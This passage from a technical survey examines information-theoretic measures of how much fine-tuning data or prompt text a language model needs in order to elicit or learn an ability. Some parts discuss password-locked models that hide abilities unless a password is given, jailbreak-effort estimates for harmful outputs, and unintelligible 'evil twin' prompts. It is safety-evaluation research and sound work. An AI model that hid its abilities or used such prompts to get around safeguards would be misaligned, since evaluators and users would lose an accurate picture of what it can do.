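A model that lacks the knowledge has to see more. Suppose a task involves $K$ equally common concepts, and the model needs $\Delta$ more bits for a question about a concept it hasn't seen than for one about a concept it has. After $n$ random examples,

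$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EDL}] \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 concepts and $\Delta$ = 1 bit, ten examples give an EDL of about 0.05 bits per example. Almost every training label carries new information, but nearly all test questions concern concepts absent from the training examples, so the final loss is almost as high as the initial one. The EDL per example peaks at about 0.30 bits after 179 examples and falls to 0.10 after 1,000, when further examples mostly repeat concepts the model has already learned.

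Donoway and colleagues' formula implies that the model has seen only 83% of the concepts at this peak, though they place the peak near complete coverage. With 100 concepts, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all.

Rare concepts have little effect on EDL. If a concept comes up in 1% of questions and learning it lowers the loss by 5 bits on each of those questions, the average loss falls by 0.05 bits. A model could therefore acquire a rare but dangerous skill with hardly any change in EDL, unless the evaluator chose test questions that require it.

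The last case separates the format of an answer from its content. A model may need only a few examples to learn to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12", but far more to learn how to find the answer. Learning the format absorbs some bits early, and the EDL per example then drops before the model has learned much about the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

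### Proposed signs of elicitation and teaching

These cases suggest that EDL should change with the size of the dataset in different ways when training elicits an ability and when it teaches one. *Bits That Count* (2026), the companion paper with the experiments, found such differences across several model families and kinds of task, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues summarise them as follows:

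| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example (or per token) as the dataset grows | falls throughout | rises at first |
| Total EDL compared with the improvement | small | large |
| EDL per trained parameter at which an adapter falls behind full fine-tuning | about 0.01 to 0.1 bits | more than 1 bit |

The models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion. In many elicitation cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as expected from the coin-flip case.

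The best evidence comes from experiments that changed what a model knew beforehand. In one, the researchers first taught a model multiplication written with the operator sign, then measured EDL on a related target task. The earlier training lowered the information required by a factor of 10 to 100, and a task that had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation. Because the researchers deliberately changed the model's prior knowledge, the result has fewer possible explanations than a difference between two separate models would.

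The thresholds for adapters are harder to interpret. The smallest standard adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so the table implies that it falls behind once it has to absorb 30,000 to 300,000 bits in elicitation, or more than 3 million in teaching. The teaching threshold could mean that the adapter is full, since 1 bit per parameter is close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. But at the upper elicitation threshold of 0.1 bits per parameter, the adapter would be only a twentieth full, so something other than storage must be limiting it. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of the thresholds open.

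Testing whether elicitation takes little information is easier with models whose abilities are known in advance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) creates such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The researchers then try to restore the good answers without the password. In one experiment, they locked a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights by training it to imitate the poor code of a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations restored most of its coding ability, as did reinforcement learning.

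In a talk on this work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, one of the researchers reported that eight examples restored most of a locked model's performance on MATH, a set of competition problems. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took more examples, but not necessarily more bits. If the locked model guesses evenly among the four options, each MMLU answer carries 2 bits, while a worked solution to a maths problem can run to hundreds of tokens, so eight solutions may well contain more information than fifty multiple-choice answers.

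These results show that a hidden ability can be recovered with little fine-tuning, but this may not always be true, because the lock was recently added to a model that still uses the ability whenever the prompt contains the password. An ability that a model has never displayed under any prompt may be harder to recover.

### What the count leaves out

EDL does not count the information in the starting weights, the questions or the training algorithm. Leaving out the weights is intentional, since the aim is to find out what the model lacked, but it means the result applies only to one version of a model. In the multiplication experiment, the second count left out information that the model had gained in the first round of training.

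The questions are a more serious omission. Someone choosing 1,000 training questions from a pool of 2,000 can do so in about $2^{1994}$ ways, so the choice could carry up to 1,994 bits. If the answers are yes or no and the model starts with even guesses, a code based on those guesses needs at most 1,000 bits for the labels. The EDL formula assumes that the examples are drawn at random, in which case the selection carries no message. But people who want to bring out an ability often choose their examples with care, as Zhou and colleagues did for LIMA. Finding the one question on which eight rules disagree is much of the work of picking out the right rule, but the count includes only the answer. The data programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured have to contain the questions, so their measurement includes them.

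The training algorithm affects the result more directly. Donoway and colleagues call this dependence "not a defect but a feature", because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. They recommend using the same algorithm for all measurements in a comparison, or varying it deliberately.

Their own proof that the algorithm matters is a good test of this defence. They compare two versions of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, one with a learning rate ten times lower than the other. If both train long enough on a simple problem, they reach the same final weights, but the slower one has higher losses during the first pass. Suppose its losses on four labels are 2, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 bits, while the faster one's are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If both have a final loss of 0.4 bits per label, the EDL is 5.8 bits for the slower version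 and 2.4 for the faster one.

The two final models are identical, so they contain the same information. EDL therefore depends on how a model was trained, not just on its final weights. The slower algorithm also gets the higher value, which counts against the claim that EDL measures how efficiently an algorithm extracts information. Donoway and colleagues ask which algorithms would maximise EDL "and thus learning efficiency", but a developer could raise EDL just by slowing learning during the first pass. Elsewhere in the paper, they concede that slow early learning inflates the code length on which EDL is based.

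Batch size can have an even larger effect. Models usually train on several examples at once, and EDL counts the loss on every label in a batch before the model has learned from any of them. Suppose one example is enough to lower a model's loss from 2 bits per label to 0.4. If the model trains on 64 examples one at a time, its loss is 2 bits on the first label and 0.4 bits on each of the other 63, so the EDL is 1.6 bits. If all 64 are in one batch, its loss is 2 bits on every label and the EDL is 102.4 bits, although the model ends with the same loss.

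Measuring the loss on a whole batch before training on it matters most for elicitation, where the first few examples produce nearly all the improvement. In teaching, the loss stays high for many batches anyway, so this makes less difference. Large batches should therefore make elicitation look more like teaching. They can't easily explain the large difference *Bits That Count* found between the two, and if anything would have made it look smaller.

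Keeping the algorithm fixed, as Donoway and colleagues suggest, solves the problem when one model is tested on two similar tasks. It is less clear what "the same algorithm" means when comparing different models or training methods. When Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and the best rate changed with model size differently in the two families. Using a single rate for every model would put some at a disadvantage. Tuning the rate for each model is fairer, but it changes the algorithm from one model to the next.

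Whitney and colleagues recognised in 2020 that the choice of algorithm could make their measure less robust, and suggested combining several algorithms. One could extend this to EDL by trying many algorithms and reporting the lowest value. The search would have to be limited to algorithms that reach a given final loss, because an algorithm that never changes the model has an EDL of zero. The result would be much closer to the least information needed to reach that loss, and it would no longer reward a slow first pass.

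### Boundary or matter of degree

The table of signs looks like a two-outcome test of whether EDL per example rises at first. The rise comes from a period when surprising labels add to the description length but the model has not yet improved much on new questions.

The case with many concepts shows what happens when a model knows some of them already. Let $s$ be the share it knows. Only the others cost extra bits, and the formula becomes

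$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EDL}] \approx (1-s)\,K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

The factor $1-s$ lowers the curve without changing its shape. The curve for a model that has already learned 99 of 100 concepts peaks after 179 examples, as it does for a model that has learned none, but at a hundredth of the height. Judging by the curve's shape, fine-tuning is teaching in both cases. This is true of the one missing concept but misleading as a description of a model that could already do 99% of the task.

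The opposite error is also possible. Suppose fine-tuning conveys something quick, such as the format of the answers, in the very first example, and the 100 concepts more slowly. If the quick part amounts to $A$ bits and the concepts to $M$ bits in total, then for larger datasets the EDL per example is

$$\frac{A}{n} + \frac{M}{n}\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

The first term falls as the dataset grows, and the second rises and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero shows that their sum never rises if $A$ is larger than $(3/e - 1)M$, or about a tenth of $M$.

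| Examples | EDL per example, 5 quick bits and 100 bits of concepts | EDL per example, 12 quick bits and 100 bits of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

With 5 quick bits, the curve falls and then rises, which is the sign of teaching after a format has been learned. With 12, it falls throughout, which is the sign of elicitation, even though the model is learning the same 100 concepts. Scoring only the answer tokens would remove the format from the quick part, but not an existing ability that the first example brought out. Most real fine-tuning probably involves some teaching and some elicitation.

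The range of dataset sizes matters too. If a model needs five examples to learn a format and its loss falls steadily over those five, the EDL per example rises over the same range. A researcher whose smallest dataset has eight examples would see only the later fall in EDL per example.

The total number of bits seems more useful than the shape of the curve, provided it is reported with the resulting improvement. A very low total is ambiguous by itself, since EDL is near zero both for a model that already did the task perfectly and for one that learned nothing. If two tasks show similar improvements under the same training procedure but one takes a hundred times as many bits, the model very likely already contained much more of the information needed for the other. But a twofold difference could come from the batch size.

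The multiplication experiment could test whether there is a sharp boundary between teaching and elicitation. Researchers could teach a model a tenth of the multiplication facts beforehand, then a fifth, and so on, and measure EDL on the same target task each time. If there is a sharp boundary, EDL should drop suddenly at some point. If the case with many concepts is a good guide, each further tenth should lower EDL by about the same amount.

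## Shortest prompts, measured by length and by ease for a user

Most people who use a language model give it only text and never fine-tune it, so for them the least extra input that brings out an ability is the smallest prompt that works. "Smallest" can mean shortest in characters or tokens, or easiest for a user to come up with.

### The shortest readable prompt

Cosma (2026), in *Prompting Complexity*, uses length. The prompting complexity of a text $t$ for a model $f$ is the length of the shortest plausible, human-readable prompt that makes the model produce it:

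$$\Psi_f(t) = \min_p \{\, |p| : p \text{ is plausible and } f(p) = t \,\}.$$

Here $f$ includes the chat template and a deterministic rule for choosing each token, so a given prompt always produces the same text.

In Cosma's example, Alice types a few rough notes, has a model expand them into a long email, and sends the email to Bob, who uses the same model. Alice could have sent just the notes, since Bob's model would have expanded them into the same email. The email's prompting complexity is the length of the shortest notes that the model would expand into it.

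Users rarely need one exact text. Someone who asks for a sorting program doesn't care what the variables are called, and a prompt that had to give every name would be longer. Cosma therefore also defines a soft version, which accepts any output within a set distance of the target, and a behavioural version, which accepts any output that meets a specification.

In the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured, most of the bits are in a Python script that loads the model. Cosma's measure has no such overhead because the model itself is the interpreter, but it covers only prompts. If no plausible prompt brings out a behaviour, the behaviour's prompting complexity isn't finite, even if a 13-number adapter could produce it. The measure also has no invariance theorem, since no fixed header makes one language model run another's prompts. Cosma intends this, because a text may be easy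 to get from one model and impossible from another.

A model can read only a limited number of tokens, so trying every prompt in order of length would eventually find the shortest one that works, but there are far too many to try in practice. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a good enough prompt exists within a length limit is NP-complete. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The result holds even for a single question with a deterministic answer, as in Cosma's definition. The proof uses Transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, so finding prompts for a particular chat model could still be easier.

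### Ease for a user

In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) ask how much effort a user needs to get a harmful output from a model. One of their two measures, conversational length, is the total length of the user's messages. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "What is its population?" total 53 characters, or 424 bits at eight bits per character.

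Conversational complexity is the Kolmogorov complexity of the same messages, with the user as the reference machine:

$$CC = \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_U(u_i \mid h_{i-1}),$$

where $U$ is the user, $u_i$ is the user's $i$-th message and $h_{i-1}$ is the conversation up to that point. The model's replies add nothing to the total, but they can make the next message easier to think of. After a reply about Paris, a question about its population is an obvious one to ask. The minimum length and minimum complexity of an output are the lowest values over all conversations that lead to it.

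Burden and colleagues use LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in place of the user, because nobody can run programs on a person. They measure the complexity of a message as its code length under LLaMA-2. They acknowledge that the model's training data may not represent what people find easy to write.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, writes this division of labour into the definition. One model, $V$, runs the prompt, and another, $M$, sets its price:

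$$K_M^V(s \mid t) = \min_p \{\, c_M(p \mid t) : V(p \mid t) = s \,\},$$

where $s$ is the desired output, $t$ is the context and $c_M$ is the code length under $M$. Hernández-Orallo calls token count misleading because it gives every token the same number of bits, even one that any reader could have guessed. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, also rejects token count, because a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt irrelevant.

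### A reversal between reference learners

Burden and colleagues measured three conversations that led to the same result. The table shows the size of the user's messages in bits.

| | Conversation A | Conversation B | Conversation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 2,224 | 128 | 504 |
| zlib, an ordinary compression program | 1,480 | 128 | 408 |
| GPT-2 | 354 | 108 | 103 |
| GPT-3 | 313 | 115 | 100 |
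| LLaMA-2 | 352 | 134 | 115 |

B is the smallest as raw text and under zlib, but C is the smallest under all three language models. This is the same kind of reversal as in the earlier arithmetic example, where two untrained networks ranked two tasks in opposite orders, but here it occurs in real measurements.

This is because the language models had already learned a great deal of English. zlib starts with no knowledge of English and mainly exploits repetition, so it needs about 6.5 bits for each of C's 63 characters, while GPT-2 needs only 1.6. For each of B's 16 characters, GPT-2 needs 6.8 bits and LLaMA-2 needs 8.4. Raw text takes only 8, so LLaMA-2 gives B a lower probability than a source of random bytes would.

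For a typical English-speaking user, the language models' ranking seems more sensible. The models agree on little more than the order, though, since C is smaller than B by 5 bits under GPT-2, 15 under GPT-3 and 19 under LLaMA-2. All three learned from large amounts of English text, so their agreement is weak evidence about users with different knowledge.

A user who has seen B before can paste it. If B is on a public list of 1,000 prompts, ten bits are enough to identify it, and B becomes far easier than C. The definition allows for this, because $U$ could be a user who has the list. Burden and colleagues instead assume a standard user, and LLaMA-2's probabilities are fixed.

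These differences matter more when Burden and colleagues use complexity to estimate risk. They propose adding up the harm of all possible conversations, each weighted by $2^{-CC}$, so that easy conversations count most. C gets 32 times the weight of B under GPT-2 and about 524,000 times under LLaMA-2. They argue that the sum is an upper bound on the true risk, up to a constant, but this bound requires true Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't carry over to LLaMA-2's code lengths. They concede that the weighting may underestimate the risk from people who deliberately write complex prompts.

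Burden and colleagues compared length with complexity on 5,000 conversations from a dataset in which people had tried to make models misbehave. The correlation was 0.949, so for messages that people actually typed, length is nearly as informative as code length. But a correlation across typical messages is little guide to what a search for the minimum will find, because such a search selects for exceptions, such as a very short message that hardly anyone would think of.

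The lowest complexity among the clearly harmful conversations was 43.7 bits for a model without safety training and 73.5 bits for the best-protected model. One would hope for a difference in this direction, but the best-protected model had only 22 such conversations, compared with 1,401 for the other model, and a larger sample would probably have included one with lower complexity. The conversations also led to different outputs, so neither figure is the minimum complexity of any particular output.

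Even two models from the same family can assign different code lengths to a hint. Hernández-Orallo's test shows a model the start of a sequence, such as a list of countries in a certain order, and asks for the next terms. An item's difficulty depends on the code length of the shortest hint that leads a reference model to the right continuation, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses. Items tended to be more difficult with Qwen3-8B as the reference model than with Qwen3-14B. The smaller model predicts text less well, but the main reason was that many hints that worked on the larger model failed on the smaller one. The same model determined the code length and ran the hint, so a difference in difficulty can't be attributed to code length alone.

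### How much of a prompt is unnecessary

People don't usually look for the shortest prompt that works. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a prompt containing 1,749 characters of worked examples, which showed how to turn requests for Python functions into logical formulas. They shortened the examples with a procedure from software testing that programmers use to find the smallest input that triggers a bug. It cuts the examples into segments and deletes any segment whose removal leaves the model's answers unchanged, then repeats this with smaller segments until removing any single remaining piece would change the answers.

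They ran it on six open models with 8 to 72 billion weights, at two settings for output randomness. It removed 65.3% of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models needed little of the explanatory prose or the notes on how the examples were related, but more of the labels and logical expressions.

The length of the remaining prompt is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, because removing two pieces together might work where removing either one fails, and the procedure doesn't test different wording.

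But the bound may apply to an easier task than the original. Alfageeh and colleagues checked the model's answers on only two inputs and tested the finished prompts on the same two. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of test cases must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length for success on them to carry over to new cases. Llama-3.3-70B's shortened examples have about 29 tokens, so two inputs are far too few to show that the examples still teach the general task.

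Shortened examples also worked less well on other models when little was left of them. With the least random setting, Llama-3.3-70B's examples, at 29 tokens, averaged less than 50% accuracy on the other models, while Gemma-2-9B's, at 90 tokens, averaged 96.7%. Qwen-2.5-32B's examples, at 63 tokens, produced no valid output on any other model. A prompt that is nearly as short as possible for one model may lack something another model needs, as one would expect without an invariance theorem.

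A 65% cut in characters is probably a smaller cut in bits, because the remaining fragments are harder to predict than ordinary prose. Suppose the original examples take 1.3 bits per character, about the rate at which GPT-2 codes conversation A, and the fragments take 3. The total then falls by 20%, from about 2,270 bits to 1,820. If the fragments took 4 bits per character, the shortened examples would take more bits than the originals, so shortening a prompt can increase its complexity for a user.

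### Why the best prompts can look strange

Nobody can check whether a short prompt for a large language model is the shortest. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* by studying prompts made of zeros and ones, which are few enough that they could try them all. They trained small networks to predict such sequences and calculated the predictions of an ideal learner that knows how the training data arose.

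In one experiment, each training sequence came from one of two equally common coins, which landed heads 20% and 70% of the time. The task was to find a prompt that made the predictor expect 70% heads. The best prompt of any given length consists entirely of heads, rather than a typical sample from the 70% coin, such as seven heads and three tails.

This is easy to explain if you know the training data. The predictor only has to work out which of the two coins it is seeing. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, and each tail multiplies them by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. Seven heads and three tails give odds of about 339 to 1, while ten heads give about 276,000 to 1. Five heads give about 525 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the typical sample provides with twice as many flips.

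The same prompt would lead to a different prediction if the predictor had been trained differently. If every possible bias had been equally common in training, the ideal learner would give heads a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, after ten heads. After seven heads and three tails, the probability would be 8/12, or about 67%, which is much closer to the 70% we want.

Expert demonstrations can also be longer than necessary. In another experiment, Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on records of players of varying skill choosing between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. The prompt had to make the predictor play well on new machines. The best prompts showed a player who hardly explored and mostly stuck with the more rewarding machine. They achieved the same expected return as expert demonstrations four times as long. Measuring this ability by the number of expert moves needed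 to elicit it would therefore give a figure four times too high.

Even exhaustive search did not reliably find these prompts, because it estimated performance from a sample of games and many prompts performed almost equally well. With 100,000 simulated games per candidate, it identified a best prompt only about 80% of the time. This matters less for measuring capability than for explaining prompts, since a nearly optimal prompt still gives a good upper bound.

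Wenliang and colleagues also tested prompts on GPT-2 and Gemma-3, which they fine-tuned on film reviews. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write prompts meant to make the models expect positive or negative reviews. The best prompt for predicting reviews of one sentiment didn't always express that sentiment. The best prompts tended to be very short, as other researchers had found. But in another of the coin experiments, the best prompt could suddenly become much longer when the search allowed a few more flips. Some reports that short prompts work best may therefore reflect searches that stopped too early.

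### What "plausible" assumes

Cosma restricts the search to plausible text to keep it close to how people write prompts. Without the restriction, the shortest prompt might be a string that no person would write. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues (2024) used optimisation to find unintelligible prompts that have the same effect as ordinary ones. These prompts often work on other models too, so they can't depend only on the quirks of one network.

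The shortest plausible prompt is at least as long as the shortest prompt of any kind, so its length is an upper bound on what the model lacks. This length is a better measure than the unrestricted minimum of what an ordinary user has to supply. It may be far too high for an attacker with an automated search, because the search can include gibberish.

Requiring prompts to be plausible can make some texts harder to produce. A model can usually produce a string of random letters if the prompt contains the string and an instruction to repeat it, so the shortest prompt is usually not much longer than the string. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity has the same kind of upper bound, because a program can always contain its output and print it. But if a prompt that contains random letters isn't plausible, the string may have no valid prompt at all.

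"Plausible" could mean probable or typical, and the two meanings conflict in the coin example. With a 70% coin, ten heads in a row have a probability of 2.8%, while any particular sequence of seven heads and three tails has a probability of 0.22%. The best prompt is therefore the most probable sequence of its length, but its proportion of heads is atypical. It would pass a rule based on probability but not one that admits only typical samples of the task.

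A probability rule needs a predictor to supply the probabilities. The role of this predictor is clearer in Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, who treat the search for a prompt as Bayesian inference. They argue that ordinary optimisation produces unintelligible prompts because the problem doesn't have a well-defined solution. Their method finds prompts that are both effective and readable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt $p$ given the desired answer $a$ is proportional to $P(p)\,P(a \mid p)$. In bits, the best prompt minimises

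$$-\log_2 P(p) - \log_2 P(a \mid p).$$

The first term is the prompt's code length, which depends on how probable we considered the prompt before seeing what it does. If a language model supplies $P(p)$, this length is the same kind of quantity that Burden and colleagues calculate with LLaMA-2. The second term measures how well the prompt works.

Cosma's restriction can be seen as a cruder version of this measure, in which an implausible prompt scores infinity and every plausible prompt scores its length. Someone still has to decide which prompts are plausible, and the answer depends on what the judge knows. A line of chess notation, for example, looks like gibberish to readers who haven't learned the notation.

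Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose a prompt counts as plausible if encoding it with the judge takes at most seven bits per character. Conversation B would pass with GPT-2 as the judge, at 6.8 bits, but fail with LLaMA-2, at 8.4 bits. The shortest valid input would then be B's 16 characters under GPT-2 and C's 63 characters under LLaMA-2. With a stricter limit of three bits, B would fail under all three language models, so a sensible limit avoids the disagreement in this case. But some prompts will be close to any limit, and a search for the shortest prompt is likely to find them.

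## The value of a prompt when the model is its own reference machine

Pass measures the value of a prompt by how much harder it would be to get a given output, such as a proof or a program, from the same model without the prompt. It doesn't use the prompt's length because length is a poor guide to how much a prompt helps.

### Randomness as the program

Cosma's measure treats the prompt as the program and the model as the machine that runs it. In Pass's measure, the model and the prompt together are the machine. A language model usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has calculated, and Pass's program fixes these random choices so that the machine prints the target.

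A single random number between 0 and 1 can supply all these choices. As in arithmetic coding, each possible output has its own piece of the interval, whose width equals its probability. A program is the first few binary digits of the number, and it forces the output $z$ if every number that starts with those digits lies in $z$'s piece. $K_M(z \mid p)$ is the length of the shortest program that forces $z$ when the model $M$ has the prompt $p$.

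Suppose that without a prompt, $z$ has the piece from 0.3 to 0.4. Four digits are enough, because every number starting with 0.0101 in binary lies between 0.3125 and 0.375. Three digits leave a range of 0.125, which is wider than the piece. With the prompt, $z$'s piece runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Two digits are now enough, because numbers starting with 0.01 lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The value of the prompt is the difference:

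$$\mathrm{Val}_M(p; z) = K_M(z) - K_M(z \mid p) = 4 - 2 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

Pass proves that the program length is always within two bits of the target's code length:

$$0 \le K_M(z \mid p) - \left(-\log_2 P_M(z \mid p)\right) < 2.$$

The digit string can't be shorter than the code length, because $m$ binary digits specify a range of width $2^{-m}$, which has to fit inside the piece. It is less than two bits longer because every piece of width $w$ contains such a range wider than $w/4$. The extra length arises when the piece doesn't line up with these ranges. For example, a piece from 0.26 to 0.74 has a code length of only 1.06 bits but needs three digits, because it narrowly fails to cover either the range from 0.25 to 0.5 or the range from 0.5 to 0.75.

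Pass therefore works with the probabilities directly and subtracts their logarithms:

$$\text{value of } p \text{ for } z = \log_2 P_M(z \mid p) - \log_2 P_M(z).$$

In the example, the prompt raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, so its value is 2.58 bits. For a target of $n$ tokens, the calculation needs $2(n+1)$ probabilities, one with the prompt and one without it for each token and for the marker that ends the output. Cosma's measure has no comparable shortcut.

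Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, had already scored a person's contribution as this quantity divided by the code length of the output without the prompt. If a prompt lowers the code length of a poem from 300 bits to 150, they attribute half of the poem's information to the person who wrote the prompt. They had models write news articles, poems and abstracts from a full human text, a summary, a title or just a subject, and the score fell in that order. In 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts, human judges picked the text with the higher score as the one with the larger human contribution. Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

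They also scored texts from models such as GPT-4o using the probabilities of Llama-3 or Mistral. The order of the four kinds of input stayed the same, so the score can detect large differences in human input even when the probabilities come from a model that didn't generate the text.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer depends on that reasoning, which differs from run to run. Averaging the probability over runs gives rare successes a lot of weight. Suppose one run in a billion finds the decisive idea and then gives the answer with certainty, while every other run gives it with probability $10^{-12}$. The average is about a thousand times the typical probability.

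A hint may also shorten the model's reasoning without making the final answer more likely. If the model always reaches the answer eventually, comparing final probabilities assigns zero value to a hint that cuts the reasoning from 10,000 tokens to 100.

Pass deals with the second difficulty by using Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_q \{\, |q| + \log_2 t(q) : U(q) = x \,\},$$

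where $t(q)$ is the number of steps that program $q$ takes. The logarithm comes from the cost of a search. A systematic search that gives shorter programs more time will find a program of length $\ell$ that runs for $t$ steps after about $2^{\ell}\,t$ steps in total. The logarithm of that number is $\ell + \log_2 t$, so one more bit of length costs as much as doubling the running time.

*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) illustrates this with prime numbers. The fastest known method for producing an $n$-bit prime without randomness took about $2^{n/2}$ steps. The program is short, so a 1,000-bit prime produced this way has very low Kolmogorov complexity. But the method gives an upper bound of about 500 bits on the prime's Levin complexity, nearly all of it from the running time.

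For a reasoning model, Pass's procedure has four steps:

1. Let the model reason until it stops, and keep the text.
2. At every possible stopping point, cut the reasoning off, calculate the code length of the target from there, and add the logarithm of the cost so far.
3. Keep the lowest of these totals.
4. Repeat this for many runs and take the median.

For one run with reasoning $H$, the first three steps give

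$$\widetilde{Kt}(z \mid p; H) = \min_t \left\{ -\log_2 P_M(z \mid p, H_{\le t}) + \log_2 \kappa(t) \right\},$$

where $H_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the reasoning and $\kappa(t)$ is the total cost, in tokens, of an attempt that stops there. The prompt's value is the median without the prompt minus the median with it.

The table gives an invented example with one run for each condition.

| Cost of the attempt | Probability without the hint | Total | Probability with the hint | Total |
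|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens (6 bits) | 1/1,024 (10 bits) | 16 bits | 1/16 (4 bits) | 10 bits |
| 256 tokens (8 bits) | 1/32 (5 bits) | 13 bits | 1/2 (1 bit) | 9 bits |
| 1,024 tokens (10 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) | 11 bits | 1/2 (1 bit) | 11 bits |

The lowest totals are 11 bits without the hint and 9 with it, so the hint is worth 2 bits. At the earliest stopping point, it seemed to be worth 6. The model can make up for most of the missing hint by reasoning for longer, which the measure allows but counts toward the total.

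The median deals with the other difficulty, because one lucky run in a billion hardly changes it. It also has a theoretical precedent. Lu and Oliveira describe a form of complexity in which the sender and receiver share a random string, and the message must be short for at least two thirds of the possible strings. In Pass's measure, the reasoning takes the place of the shared string, and the required fraction is one half. The model's reasoning therefore adds nothing to the description length, whatever it contains, and counts only through the resources used to produce it.

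### Bits of value as a saving in tokens

Pass proves that a prompt worth $b$ bits lowers the typical cost of reproducing the target by a factor of $2^b$. To see why, hold one run's reasoning fixed and sample answers from it until the target appears. If each attempt succeeds with probability $g$, it takes $1/g$ attempts on average. With $\kappa$ tokens per attempt, the expected cost is $\kappa/g$, and

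$$\log_2 \frac{\kappa}{g} = -\log_2 g + \log_2 \kappa,$$

which is the quantity that the procedure minimises over stopping points. In the table, the best totals of 11 and 9 bits correspond to costs of 2,048 and 512 tokens, a fourfold saving.

The conversion between bits and tokens also holds for the median of many runs, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the runs. Suppose three runs have totals of 3, 11 and 12 bits, which correspond to 8, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The median total is 11 bits, and the median number of tokens is $2^{11}$. The conversion doesn't hold for averages. The average total is about 8.7 bits, which corresponds to roughly 406 tokens, but the average number of tokens is about 2,051.

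This measure counts the tokens needed to reproduce a target that the evaluator already has. Somebody who doesn't know the answer can't tell which stopping point is best, and may not recognise the right answer when it appears. Because the measure counts only tokens, it also leaves out the work of thinking up the hint.

### Twelve school maths problems

Pass tried the measure on twelve GSM8K problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The prompt was the first step of each problem's reference solution. In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, the number doubles on the second, and it falls by 200 on the third. The first step is that 600 birds visited on the second day, and the target is the three-day total, 1,300. For each problem, Pass sampled 64 runs with the step and 64 without it. By default, the measure weighted each token generated 32 times as heavily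 as each token read.

In six of the twelve problems, the step's value was positive at the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile. In five of these six, the step made the correct answer less likely before any reasoning, and in the sixth it helped only slightly. The drop may occur because a model that has to answer right after reading "600" is more likely to give that number as its answer. Once the model could reason, it reached a high probability of the correct answer sooner with the step than without it. A measure that ignores reasoning, such as the score by Xie and colleagues, would have given the step's value the wrong sign in those five problems.

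In the other six problems, the step was correct, but its effect was harmful, negligible or mixed. Sometimes it helped the runs at one end of the distribution and hurt those at the other, so whether its value was positive or negative depended on the percentile.

Pass also recalculated the values as if the reasoning were already written and the model only had to read it, which takes much less computation. In several cases, the value fell nearly to zero, as expected if the step mainly saved the model some writing. In others, a substantial advantage remained, so the step had probably also led the model to better reasoning.

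The experiment is too small to show how often a correct first step helps. With 64 runs per condition, Pass's theorem guarantees only that the two estimated medians lie between the true 30th and 70th percentiles, with about 98% probability. Narrowing this to the 45th and 55th percentiles with 95% probability would take about 880 runs per condition. The guarantee is conservative, but Pass gives no confidence intervals, so some of the signs may be due to chance. The reversal in five of six cases is better evidence for Pass's main point, which requires only that reasoning *can* change the verdict.

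A text's value also depends on where it appears. Pass put the step at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. In a preliminary test, putting the same step in the user's message had much less effect, possibly because the model treated it as a claim to check.

### Padding, triggers and misleading prompts

The measure depends heavily on what counts as the target. Suppose a model proves a theorem without help, and someone adds a comment of 100 random tokens to the proof. At 17 bits per token, the comment adds about 1,700 bits to the target's code length. A prompt that supplies those tokens and gets the model to copy them saves nearly all of those bits but contributes nothing to the proof. The score by Xie and colleagues has the same weakness. If the proof takes 300 bits, the prompt gets credit for about 85% of the total code length.

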